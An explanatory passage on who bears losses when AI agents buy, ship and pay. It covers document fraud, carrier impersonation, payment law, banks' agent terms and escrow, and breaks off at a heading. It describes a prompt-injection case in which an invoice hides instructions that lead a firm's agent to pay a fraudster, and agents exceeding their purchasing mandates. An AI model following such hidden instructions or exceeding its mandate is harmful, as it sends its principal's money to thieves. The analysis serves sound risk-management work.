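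Courts do allow banks to refuse payment for fraud, though the exception is narrow. In a New York case from 1941, *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation*, a buyer alleged that a seller had shipped cow hair and rubbish instead of bristles. The court let the buyer's suit to block payment go ahead. In *United City Merchants v Royal Bank of Canada* (1982), somebody had dated a bill of lading a day early so that the shipment appeared to meet its deadline. The House of Lords decided that the bank should have paid anyway, because the seller hadn't known the date was false. The pump maker would therefore need good evidence, within days, that the supplier itself had been dishonest.

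An AI system could quickly compare documents with a list of requirements. The supplier could use one to find a misspelled name before going to the bank. It's much riskier to treat consistent documents as genuine, since a language model can also produce an invoice, packing list and certificate that agree in every detail. A checker should look up the bill of lading number in the carrier's system and ask the inspection company whether it issued the certificate, using contact details that don't come from the documents.

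The pump maker also shouldn't let its agent pay on documents alone just because banks do. A bank that pays against complying documents can normally recover the money from its customer, even if the documents turn out to be false. If the agent pays the supplier directly against false documents, the pump maker can recover the money only from the supplier.

### Electronic bills of lading

A paper bill works because only one person can hold an original at a time. The supplier could email an ordinary computer file to two buyers, so the law has to define what it means to possess an electronic bill.

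In the UK, the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 gives an electronic bill the same legal effect as a paper one if a reliable system manages it. The system must distinguish the bill from copies, protect it against unauthorised changes, let only one person control it at a time, and end the supplier's control once the supplier transfers it. Other countries can adopt a similar United Nations model law from 2017. Identigate lists the UK, Singapore, France and Bahrain as having the necessary legal framework. Where the law doesn't recognise electronic bills, platforms must rely on contracts between their users, which may not bind an outsider who claims the cargo.

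Most bills of lading are still on paper. Nearly 5% of bills in container shipping were electronic in the first half of 2024, according to GTR's *Half of firms eBL-ready but bank adoption lags, survey finds*. Identigate, which has an interest in selling digital identity services, gives 11% for 2025. In ICC's *Survey shows steady rise of global adoption of electronic Bills of Lading* (2024), 49.2% of responding firms use electronic bills, but this includes firms that mostly use paper.

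One obstacle to electronic bills of lading has been that the supplier, carrier, bank and buyer all had to join the same platform. In June 2026, five providers adopted a common standard for passing bills between platforms, according to *The electronic bill of lading and the architecture of trust* (2026) by DCSA, a standards body for container shipping. Lack of awareness seems to be a smaller obstacle. *Accelerating Electronic Bill of Lading Adoption* (2026), by the HKUST Li & Fung Supply Chain Institute, found that about 40% of the firms most aware of electronic bills still used only paper, compared with 33% of those with some awareness.

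Electronic bills would let an AI agent handle title to goods directly. That is convenient, but a faulty agent could give away $18,000 of valves with a single message, whereas a person has to mail a paper bill. The UK act treats people who act jointly as one person, so a company could require two approvals for each transfer without losing the bill's legal effect. The pump maker could let its agent prepare a transfer but let only a manager complete it.

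### Thieves who pose as carriers

A driver can also arrive with apparently correct paperwork and be working for a thief. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes how criminals take over a genuine trucking company's identity. They email the company a link, for instance to a supposed complaint about its service, and the link installs software that gives them control of its computers. They then use its account on a load board, a website where companies advertise shipments, to bid for real cargo.

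The thieves also change the company's contact details in the records of the US trucking regulator and update its insurance information. They pass the job to a driver, who may not know about the theft, and supply an altered bill of lading that shows a new destination. Other drivers collect the goods there and take them for resale. Sometimes the thieves demand a ransom from the broker in exchange for the load's location.

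The pump maker's agent could do everything a careful buyer normally does and still book this truck for $900. The carrier's registration is genuine, its safety record is good and it has insurance. If the agent calls the telephone number in the federal records, the thief answers. The driver who arrives at the supplier's dock may have a real licence and believe the job is legitimate.

Vetting a carrier also fails when criminals buy a reputable trucking company and use its name to collect goods they never deliver. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) reports that these thefts fell in the second quarter of 2026, while thefts using hacked email accounts or redirected shipments stayed fairly steady.

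Verisk's CargoNet database recorded 2,072 cargo crimes in the US and Canada in the first nine months of 2026, down from 2,755 in the same period of 2025. But estimated losses rose 39% to $718.9 million, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026), because thieves chose more valuable loads. Thefts with a documented value averaged $448,456. A pallet of valves worth $18,000 is therefore a less attractive target than a trailer of computer equipment, although metals were the second most commonly stolen category in the third quarter.

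"Fictitious pickups", in which someone obtains a shipment by deception, made up 25% of cargo theft incidents in the third quarter, up from 18% a year earlier (FleetOwner, *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents*, 2026). The number of these crimes probably didn't increase, since 25% of 547 incidents is about 137, and 18% of the roughly 816 incidents a year earlier is about 147. Other kinds of cargo theft fell much faster, which suggests that whatever has been reducing theft works less well against impersonation.

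The FBI advises companies to confirm each pickup through a second channel before releasing a load, and to photograph the driver, licence, truck and number plate. Verisk (2025) recommends calling a number already on file, the same precaution as for changed bank details. Here that means a number from the company's own file, not the federal record. The pump maker could call that number to get the driver's name and the truck's plate number, then send both to the supplier's dock with a one-time pickup code. The company has no number on file for a new carrier, so a person should review that carrier's first booking.

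A thief can also wait until a legitimate carrier has collected the goods and then send the carrier a new delivery address. Verisk warns that this gets past controls that cover only the choice of carrier. Any change of destination should therefore need a new approval, and the agent shouldn't be able to give it based on an email alone. A tracking device on the pallet can alert the company if the truck leaves its route.

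### Seals, scales, inspectors and customs

Other handover controls check the cargo itself, and each leaves a different gap.

| Control | What it can reveal | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| A numbered seal on the container doors | Somebody opened the doors on the way | Goods that were missing before anyone applied the seal |
| Weighing | Missing or extra goods | Scrap of the same weight |
| Independent inspection | Wrong or defective goods | A switch after the inspector leaves |
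| Customs hold | Banned or wrongly described imports | Most shipments, since officers open only a few |
| Dangerous-goods declaration | A need for special packing or handling | A wrong description by the shipper |

These checks work better together. An inspector could count the valves, watch workers load them, apply the seal and send its number directly to the pump maker. When the container arrives, the dock workers would check that the seal has the same number before breaking it. An agent can compare seal numbers and weights and refuse to release payment if they differ. But it can't see inside the container, so it still needs a person or an instrument there.

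Dangerous-goods declarations matter most because a false one can kill people before the cargo reaches anyone who might check it. In May 1996, a maintenance company sent old oxygen generators as cargo on ValuJet Flight 592, with a shipping document that wrongly described them as empty. A fire broke out in the hold and all 110 people on board died. Mechanics had signed work cards saying they had fitted safety caps to the generators, but they hadn't.

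Valves aren't normally dangerous, but a supplier might add a few cans of flammable sealant to the same box. An agent that fills in the declaration from the order would leave out the sealant, so the person who packed the box should confirm its contents.

Customs officers can hold a shipment until they are satisfied with the paperwork or have examined the goods, and neither the buyer nor the seller can override them. A hold therefore doesn't depend on the pump maker's agent. But the release of the valves is poor evidence of their quality, because the officer has decided only that they may enter the country.

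### Two people must release a flight

US airlines have a stronger form of shared control. A ground dispatcher plans each scheduled flight with the captain and monitors it on the way. Under the federal aviation rule *Responsibility for dispatch release* (eCFR), both must sign a release before departure, and they may do so only if "they both believe that the flight can be made with safety".

A flight can leave only if the captain and the dispatcher both agree. According to eCFR's *Flight Operations*, the dispatcher must cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it can't continue safely. The dispatcher's responsibility continues after take-off, unlike a carrier check that ends once the truck has left. In an emergency that leaves no time for agreement, the captain may deviate from the rules as far as safety requires, but the dispatcher may act alone only after failing to reach the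 captain. Anyone who declares an emergency must report any deviation in writing.

An AI agent couldn't legally be the dispatcher. eCFR's *Aircraft Dispatchers* requires a person who is at least 23, holds a certificate, and has passed a knowledge test and a practical test. The dispatcher can let someone else sign the release for a particular flight but can't delegate the authority to dispatch. An agent might conceivably sign, but only after the dispatcher has decided to dispatch the flight. The captain must be a qualified pilot and commands the aircraft and crew, so an agent is even further from qualifying for that role.

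There are also good reasons for the restriction. Deterrence, which doesn't work on an agent, is especially strong for a captain who is on the plane. The airline may also have set the agent to reduce delays, which is exactly the pressure that dispatchers are supposed to resist. FAA guidance repeats a recommendation from US accident investigators that airlines shouldn't suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. (The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation.)

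The arrangement would be useful for trucks even without an agent in either role. A load could require approval from both the supplier's dock supervisor and a manager at the pump maker, so either could stop it. Changing the destination would require both approvals again. Requiring two approvals would also cause more false alarms. If each person wrongly refuses 2% of good loads, independently of the other, about 4% of good loads will be delayed. That may be acceptable for a $450,000 trailer but excessive for the $90 box of sample valves.

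### AI in dispatch, freight and customs

AI already advises flight dispatchers. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that Alaska Airlines has used a program called Flyways AI since 2021. The program combines data on weather, wind and air traffic to suggest more efficient routes, and the dispatcher chooses. The airline says this saves roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. Delta and United also work with the program's maker, which has an $875 million FAA contract to help manage all US airspace. Officials say the aim is to help air traffic controllers, not replace them.

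The software might send a plane towards a storm because it predicts that the storm will clear before the plane arrives (Fortune, 2021). A dispatcher who doubts the forecast can veto the route and choose another. But Alaska expected its dispatchers to accept more suggestions as they got used to the software. This is fine if the suggestions are good, but the joint decision becomes a weaker check if the captain relies on the same forecast.

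Freight companies use AI agents for routine work. C.H. Robinson, a large US freight broker, announced in 2025 that its agents had carried out more than three million shipping tasks, such as quoting prices and processing orders. A wrong quote can cost the broker money, but it doesn't put goods on a truck. Letting an agent choose an unfamiliar carrier and release cargo to it would be much riskier because, by the FBI's account, a thief can easily satisfy the checks an agent can make online.

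In the US, anyone who handles customs business for another company needs a customs broker's licence, and the broker must supervise the work. An agent could draft the import declaration for the valves, including their value, origin and tariff code, for a licensed broker to review. The pump maker can also file for itself, but it must use reasonable care and may face penalties for mistakes. An agent that picks the wrong tariff code could repeat the error on every shipment for months before a customs officer notices, so the pump maker should have somebody check the code the first time and lock it for later orders.

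## Reversing a transaction and deciding who bears the loss

Some bad orders will pass all these checks, and somebody will have to bear the loss. Whether the pump maker can recover its $18,000 depends on how it paid and what went wrong. A thief might steal the agent's login and send himself the money. The agent might exceed its mandate by ordering 4,000 valves. A fraudster might deceive the agent with a false invoice. Or the supplier might deliver exactly what the agent ordered, but the valves are wrong for the pump.

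Payers generally have the most protection against theft and the least against a wrong purchase, such as the flights booked for the wrong weekend in Wagman's holiday example. Wagman lists five parties who might bear the loss, and no rule today determines which of them does: the user who gave an ambiguous instruction, the company whose model misread it, the seller whose own agent negotiated worse terms, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment company.

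### When a payment becomes final

| US payment method | When it becomes final | Who can reverse it | What the payer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | In practice, when the time for disputes runs out, often after about 120 days | The card issuer, under the card network's rules | That the cardholder didn't authorise the payment, or that the goods didn't arrive or weren't as described |
| Ordinary bank transfer (ACH) | Usually within a day or two, with exceptions for some errors and unauthorised debits | Either side's bank, depending on the problem | A missing authorisation, a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient |
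| Business wire | Usually the same day, when the recipient's bank accepts it | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | An unauthorised order, or a mistake such as a duplicate |
| Instant payment | Within seconds | In practice the recipient, whose bank can pass on a request to return the money | Whatever persuades the recipient |
| Stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency | When the blockchain confirms it, often within seconds or minutes | Nobody on the network, though some issuers can freeze tokens | Usually grounds for a court order or a police request |

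ACH is the US network for direct debits and routine transfers. A consumer's bank can usually send back an unauthorised debit for 60 days, but a business often has only two banking days. If the pump maker's own bank sent the money, that bank can try to reverse a duplicate or a wrong amount within five banking days, although the supplier may already have spent it.

A payer can sometimes get a refund for a payment that nobody can reverse. If a thief sends an instant payment from a consumer's account, the thief's bank treats the transfer as final, but the consumer's bank may have to replace the money from its own funds. The consumer's bank then bears the loss unless it recovers the money from the thief.

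### How a card dispute works

Cards offer the most developed process for a payer who is unhappy with a purchase:

1. The cardholder tells the issuer, the bank that provided the card, what went wrong. For credit card billing errors, US law allows 60 days after the issuer sends the statement. The card networks' own rules often allow longer.
2. The issuer decides whether the complaint fits one of the network's categories. It often gives the cardholder a temporary credit.
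3. The issuer sends a chargeback, a demand for the money, to the seller's bank, which normally takes the amount from the seller.
4. The seller accepts the chargeback or contests it with evidence, such as the order and the delivery record. A signed mandate could be useful here to either side.
5. The issuer considers the evidence. If it finds for the seller, it takes back the temporary credit.
6. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides, and the losing bank usually pays a fee as well.

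This process would help if the hotel had advertised a beach that didn't exist, but it wouldn't help much if the agent had booked flights for the wrong weekend, because the airline could show that it had sold the seats the agent asked for.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase. Under US credit card law, shoppers can dispute a charge as a billing error if the seller didn't deliver the goods as agreed. Debit card law has no equivalent, so the shopper has to rely on the card network's rules. The billing-error law doesn't cover business credit cards either, so the pump maker has to rely on its card contract.

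US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if it is by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. The journalist whose agent bought eggs would have had trouble meeting either condition, because he had logged the agent in to a shop that held his card, and he benefited if he ate the eggs.

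American Express has gone further than the law requires. Its Agent Purchase Protection extends the company's safeguards to transactions by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that in November 2026 it was the only card provider to offer protection against incorrect AI purchases.

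### Consumer accounts and Regulation E

Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers most electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts "without actual authority" and that doesn't benefit the consumer. A consumer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days of learning about the theft loses at most $50. After those two days, the limit rises to $500. A consumer who doesn't report a theft within 60 days of the bank sending the statement showing the theft can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the transfer.

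An important exception is that a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card, code or password to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The regulation's official commentary applies the exception to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the permission, and makes the consumer fully liable. Backbase's *AI in banking*, a software company's blog post, gives the example of someone who lends a card to a friend to buy a sandwich, and the friend buys a Tesla.

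An agent that exceeds its mandate is in much the same position as the friend. Its user will therefore probably bear the loss, and will remain exposed until they notify the bank, even if they have already told the agent to stop.

The exception covers giving access to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. Arguing that software is neither probably wouldn't help the consumer, because an unauthorised transfer also has to come from a person other than the consumer. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer made the transfer. If the company running the agent made it, the exception would apply because the consumer gave that company the password.

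The consumer has a much better case if a hacker steals the password from that company. The hacker is a person who had no authority and didn't get the password from the consumer. A careless consumer is still protected. Under the official commentary, even a consumer who writes a PIN on the card keeps the normal limits on liability.

Prompt injection is harder to classify because the fraudster never has the password and the consumer's own agent sends the payment. A consumer could argue that the fraudster started the transfer by using the agent as a tool. The bank could answer that it received a genuine instruction from software the consumer had chosen and given access to the account. The regulation's text fits both arguments fairly well.

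### Business wires and Article 4A

The pump maker's account is outside Regulation E because it belongs to a business. Its wires come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that all US states have adopted. Under Article 4A, a company can bear the loss from a payment order it never authorised if three conditions hold:

- The company and its bank agreed on a security procedure for checking that orders are genuine.
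- The procedure was "commercially reasonable".
- The bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written instruction from the company that restricts its payments.

Judges decide whether a procedure was commercially reasonable. They consider what the customer asked for, the size and frequency of its usual payments, what other procedures the bank offered, and what similar customers use. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) has customers accept its procedure as "commercially reasonable and appropriate for me", but their acceptance doesn't settle the question for a court.

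Two US cases show how security procedures can affect who bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves sent about $589,000 from a building company's account in six transfers. The bank's software had flagged the transfers as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings. The appeals court found the bank's security procedure commercially unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a company that had declined the bank's offer of dual control bore the loss after a thief wired $440,000 from its account.

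A pump maker that declines dual control so that its agent can pay suppliers faster would therefore risk both a bad payment and the loss of its claim against the bank. Written restrictions help preserve that claim. If the pump maker instructs its bank in writing to pay only two named suppliers, and the bank agrees but then pays into a thief's account, the bank can't show that it followed the instruction.

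Article 4A also lets a company avoid the loss if it can prove that the thief got neither access nor information from anyone who handled its payments or from a source it controlled. This is hard to prove when the thief stole a human clerk's password. With a rented agent, the parties would probably argue about whether the supplier's servers count as a source the pump maker controlled.

None of this protects a company against its own mistaken instructions. A security procedure checks where an order came from, so an order from the customer's agent can pass even if someone deceived the agent. The bank may also pay by account number alone if it doesn't know that the name and number belong to different people. If the agent pays an invoice with the valve supplier's name and a thief's account number, $18,000 can therefore go to the thief.

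### Whether the agent's order binds the buyer

Blocking or recovering a payment doesn't cancel the purchase. If an AI agent orders 4,000 valves and the bank blocks the payment, the supplier may still have a contract for $180,000.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, allows software to make binding contracts. Two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The law dates from 1999, when such programs mostly placed routine orders from fixed instructions, but its definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to cover a language model with a purchasing tool.

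The act also deals with errors, but in a way that favours human buyers. A person who types 4,000 instead of 400 on an automated website can cancel the order if the site gave no chance to correct the mistake, provided they report the error promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them. Because this right covers errors made by an individual, a pump maker whose AI agent typed 4,000 could use it only if the wording were read broadly.

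Another part of the act is more useful to companies. When two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the one that followed it can cancel an erroneous order if the other would have caught the error by following it too. The pump maker could agree with its supplier that both will confirm any order above 500 valves by phone. If the supplier then ships 4,000 without calling, the pump maker has a good argument for cancelling.

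Agency law treats the same order as a question of authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes its principal wants, based on what the principal has told it. The pump maker's agent has no actual authority to buy 4,000 valves, but if the company has paid for large orders placed from the same account before, the supplier may be able to rely on apparent authority.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the legal definition of agency, which concerns one "person" acting for another. Under US legal scholars' standard restatement of agency law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. Other scholars want courts to take the word "agent" more literally. Desai and Riedl cite Zittrain, who argues for applying the word's legal and social sense to AI, and Ayres and Balkin, who treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions.

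Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly, because much of it manages people through incentives and penalties, and an AI agent is software. They would rather use the law as a list of harms to prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority or serving someone else's interests. Engineers can then limit what the agent can do through APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other, train it to be loyal to its user, and have it explain its actions so that the user can correct them.

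This is sensible advice for building an agent, but a court still has to decide who pays when the engineering fails, and the two legal views can lead to different answers. If the agent is the pump maker's tool, the pump maker is responsible for nearly anything the agent does, as it would be for a faulty printer that printed ten copies of an order. If the agent is more like an employee, the pump maker can argue that it isn't bound by an order that exceeded both the agent's actual and apparent authority.

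When agency law releases a principal because a human agent lacked authority, the supplier can normally sue the agent for falsely claiming it. An AI agent has no money and can't be sued. As PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains, responsibility has to end up with a user, developer, platform or other legally recognised party. If the law released the principal of an AI agent in the same way, without making anyone else liable, the supplier would have no one to recover the loss from.

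Courts seem likely to resist that result. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That chatbot belonged to the seller and only gave advice, unlike a buyer's agent that places an order, but the tribunal's reasoning would still support the valve supplier's case.

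### Payers who fall for a trick

US law gives no general right to a refund to someone tricked into sending a bank payment. The UK introduced one in October 2024 for authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim sends the money to a fraudster. Banks must normally repay up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters' accounts. Victims who were grossly negligent can lose the refund, unless they were vulnerable.

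*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the UK defence and security institute RUSI, examines how these rules would apply to an agent. It considers a very small business that lets its agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The owner never sees the payment or clicks on anything malicious.

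If a business lets an AI agent settle its invoices and the agent makes a payment because of instructions hidden in one, the business may be able to claim a refund from its bank. UK rules require a prompt refund for unauthorised payments, and a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank can argue that the business consented in advance by letting the agent settle invoices. The business can reply that permission to pay an invoice doesn't include permission to follow hidden instructions inside it.

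The other claim is for authorised push payment fraud. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, so this business would qualify. But the rules describe a fraudster who sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and this fraudster deceived a program. RUSI concludes that the payment may fall outside both schemes, because it may be too authorised for the first and involve too little human action for the second.

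It would be odd for a business to lose its protection because a false invoice deceived its AI agent rather than its owner. An owner who personally read the invoice and paid it could probably claim a refund. The agent's involvement doesn't make the fraudster less dishonest or the receiving bank less able to spot a suspicious account. Regulators could close this gap by treating deception of a customer's software as deception of the customer.

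They would still have to decide how much care to expect, because refunding every deceived agent would give users little reason to avoid careless ones. RUSI suggests a distinction between authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and wider discretion to choose recipients. A business that grants only the narrower authority has a stronger argument that it never consented to paying a new account, particularly if it has told its bank about the limit.

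The pump maker probably couldn't use the UK scheme even if it were British, because the scheme excludes businesses with ten or more employees. It also excludes ordinary disputes with genuine sellers, so it wouldn't cover a holiday booked for the wrong weekend.

### What banks' new terms say

US banks have begun to set out in customer agreements who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a transaction. In November 2026, Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using third-party AI agents. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, Citi treats whatever the agent does as authorised by the customer, even if the agent misinterprets or contradicts its instructions. The same applies if the agent's supplier leaks the customer's login and someone else uses it. Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether the agent had authority.

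The section defines an AI agent as software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" for a customer. This definition seems broad enough to include an ordinary budgeting app, but it exempts AI tools that Citi provides.

Citibank's agreement on wires and other online transfers makes consumers and small businesses "solely responsible" for instructions from third-party agents. Under Wells Fargo's milder *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the bank may block some tools. Wells Fargo also makes customers responsible for the actions of anyone they let into their accounts, including actions taken through the bank's own AI tools.

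PNC and Citizens have reportedly taken similar positions. According to Inteligencia's summary of a TechCrunch report (*AI Agent Liability*, 2026), PNC changed its terms in the same week as Citi, and Citizens emailed a warning to customers. The banks said they wouldn't reverse transactions started by automated assistants, even if the transactions were mistakes.

CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have found personal AI agents operating inside customer accounts. Banking Dive explains that agents using a customer's own login are hard to tell apart from the customer. The bank then can't check a payment against the customer's instructions to the agent, because it has never seen them. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, banks still have to work out how to confirm an agent's authority and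 who bears the loss when the agent is wrong.

Some banks prefer to keep agents out until they have settled who is liable. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it develops protocols for deciding liability. The bank also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase planned to block agents too. In October, Citi said it didn't allow third-party agents to log in or make transactions, so its November terms presumably cover agents that get in anyway.

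The banks also have a commercial reason to be wary of agents. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. An agent that does this serves its user well. This commercial motive and the exemption for Citi's own tools make it difficult to read the terms purely as a safety measure.

A bank's terms also can't take away consumers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so the clause on leaked logins is the most doubtful part of Citi's section. If a hacker steals a consumer's login from an agent's supplier, Regulation E probably still limits the consumer's loss. Citi's sentence on errors by agents includes the words "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", which may leave room for that limit. But a customer who reads that they are responsible for everything may never make a claim.

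Business customers have less protection. Citi's additional terms for business accounts make them responsible for unauthorised access by employees or third parties using their login. Article 4A would still require a commercially reasonable procedure for wires, whatever the agreement says. For other losses, a small company may have little to rely on except its contract.

Kiplinger suggests giving an agent read-only access, or a separate account with a limited balance. Either would protect a customer better than disputing a transaction afterwards. If the account holds $500 and has no overdraft, a hacker can take at most $500, regardless of the bank's terms.

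### Charging whoever could prevent the loss most cheaply

Wagman proposes settling liability in advance, for example by asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Legal economists have long favoured this rule. A precaution is worth taking if

**B < P × L**

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss, and P is how much the precaution reduces the probability of that loss. If the party with the lowest B has to pay for the loss, that party has a reason to take the precaution.

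Suppose the agent picks the wrong dates for the holiday flights in 1 booking out of 500, and the tickets cost $1,500. A check that catches every such mistake saves an average of $3 per booking. If the user values their time at $30 an hour, looking at the dates for 20 seconds costs 17 cents, so the check is clearly worthwhile. For an $8 bottle of shampoo with the same error rate, a check would save less than 2 cents.

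The user can easily check the dates of a booking, but only if the agent's supplier shows them before the agent pays. It would make sense for the supplier to bear the loss if it never asked the user to confirm the dates, and for the user to bear it if they approved the wrong dates on a clear screen. This would give the supplier a reason to build the screen and the user a reason to read it. It would work less well if the supplier asked for approval of everything, because users would soon approve without looking and the supplier would never have to pay.

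The card industry's move to chips is a good precedent. Criminals could easily copy a card's magnetic stripe, and the issuer normally bore the loss when a counterfeit card was used in a US shop. From October 2015, the card networks moved that loss to the shop if the card had a chip and the shop couldn't read it. The issuer still paid if it hadn't provided a chip. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded fell by 76% between September 2015 and December 2018.

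The liability shift worked partly because the test was simply whether the shop had a working chip reader, so nobody needed to examine the cashier's judgement. Chips did little for online purchases, where shoppers type in a card number, and criminals moved some of their fraud there. A liability rule for agents that covered card payments but not stablecoins could likewise move some fraud to stablecoins.

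Rules for agents would need to depend on facts that a card network or court can easily verify afterwards. A test of whether the agent used poor judgement would be much harder to apply to thousands of small disputes.

| Failure | Who can probably prevent it most cheaply | What others could verify afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | The company that stored it, or a bank that offers agents nothing safer than the customer's password | Whether the agent held a full password or a limited, revocable permission |
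| Exceeded mandate | The agent's supplier, or a seller that had received the limits | Whether anyone compared the order with the limits |
| Deceived agent | Whoever could compare the new account details with an earlier record | Whether anyone confirmed the change through a known contact |
| Authorised but wrong purchase | The agent's supplier and the user together | Whether the user saw the important terms before paying |

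At a banking conference covered by PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That is a reasonable starting point, because the provider can add a check once and protect every user. It works less well when someone deceives the agent, if the user had told the agent to accept any invoice or the receiving bank ignored signs that the account belonged to a thief.

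The ability to bear a loss matters as well as the ability to prevent it. A family may struggle with a $5,000 loss that a large AI company could easily absorb, and the company can spread the cost over all its users. But a user who is guaranteed a full refund may stop checking what the AI does. An excess, like the £100 that UK banks may deduct from a fraud refund, gives the user some reason to be careful.

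The companies involved may not agree on such rules on their own. Wagman argues that private standards work well for identity and payment formats, which benefit everyone, but badly for liability, because each company would rather another bore the loss. The liability shift for chip cards avoided this problem because card networks already had contracts with both sides and could impose the rule on them.

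### Who would pay for the valves

If a thief uses the agent's login to wire the pump maker's $18,000 abroad, the pump maker would first try to recover the money from its bank. It has a reasonable claim if the bank ignored an obvious warning or a written restriction, but the claim is weak if the pump maker refused dual control, which requires a second person to approve each payment. If the agent's supplier leaked the login, the pump maker could also claim against the supplier, but software contracts commonly limit damages to about a year's fees. At $200 a month, the limit would be $2,400, which is $15,600 less than the pump maker lost.

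If the agent orders 4,000 valves by mistake, reporting the error quickly matters more than the payment method. A supplier that hears about it within an hour has probably lost nothing and may agree to cancel. Once it has cut the metal, it has good reason to insist on its $180,000. The pump maker would be in a much stronger position if the supplier had received notice of a 400-valve limit before the order. The pump maker should avoid using any of the extra valves, because keeping them after learning of the mistake could amount to accepting the order.

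An accidental double order is a less clear case. Article 4A allows a bank to cancel a duplicate wire in some cases, but if the supplier's bank has already accepted it, that bank must agree. The supplier can also argue that it received two orders and is owed two payments. Courts sometimes release a buyer from a mistake that the seller had reason to notice. Identical orders placed a minute apart would be good evidence that the seller had reason to notice, but a month apart they would look like ordinary business.

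An altered invoice could cost the pump maker $36,000, because paying a thief doesn't normally settle the debt to the supplier. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford*, a US case decided on appeal in 2018, one car dealer bought 20 vehicles from another for about $736,000. A hacker in the seller's email account sent the buyer false wire instructions, and the buyer followed them. The appeals court sent the case back for a trial to determine whether either dealer's carelessness had contributed to the loss and to allocate the loss accordingly.

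The pump maker would do badly under that approach if its agent had accepted the new account number without a call. Suppose 1 in 100 messages about changed bank details is fraudulent, and a call would catch the fraud. Calling before making an $18,000 payment would then save $180 on average, while ten minutes of a clerk's time costs perhaps $7. The supplier would share the blame if it had left its email account poorly protected.

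The pump maker has the weakest claim if it receives 400 good valves that can't withstand the pressure in its pump. The bank followed a genuine order, and the supplier delivered the part number it was given. The supplier might take the valves back for a fee. At 20%, the pump maker would pay $3,600 plus freight, and it would also face a delay.

US sales law can hold a seller responsible for unsuitable goods if the seller knew what the buyer needed them for and that the buyer was relying on it to choose. An agent that asks the supplier to recommend a valve for a pump running at 10 bar, and keeps the answer, may therefore preserve a claim that an agent ordering by part number would lose.

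## Escrow, collateral and insurance

Winning a claim is worth little if the other side can't pay or the dispute lasts a year. Many trades and professions therefore arrange compensation before the work starts. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these arrangements and proposes combining them for AI agents.

| Arrangement | What it asks of the party that might fail | What happens after a failure |
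|---|---|---|
| Escrow, used by online marketplaces | Deliver before receiving payment | The third party holding the money returns it to the buyer |
| Performance bond, used in construction | Pay a fee to a surety company and promise to repay whatever it spends | The surety pays the customer or gets the building finished, up to a limit |
| Margin, used in securities markets | Hand over cash or other assets, and add more if the position loses value | The clearing house keeps the margin and covers the rest from shared funds |
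| Liability insurance, used by doctors and lawyers | Pay a premium, usually a higher one for riskier work | The insurer compensates the injured client, up to a limit |

With escrow, the pump maker would pay $18,000 to a third party, which would release it to the valve supplier once 400 valves had arrived and passed inspection. If the valves never arrived, the pump maker would get its money back, but no compensation for a week without parts.

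A performance bond gives a builder good reason to finish the job, because the surety will seek repayment from the builder for any claim it pays. Margin works similarly, since traders lose their own assets first. Insurance covers most of the loss for the person who made the mistake, so insurers have to worry more about carelessness.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

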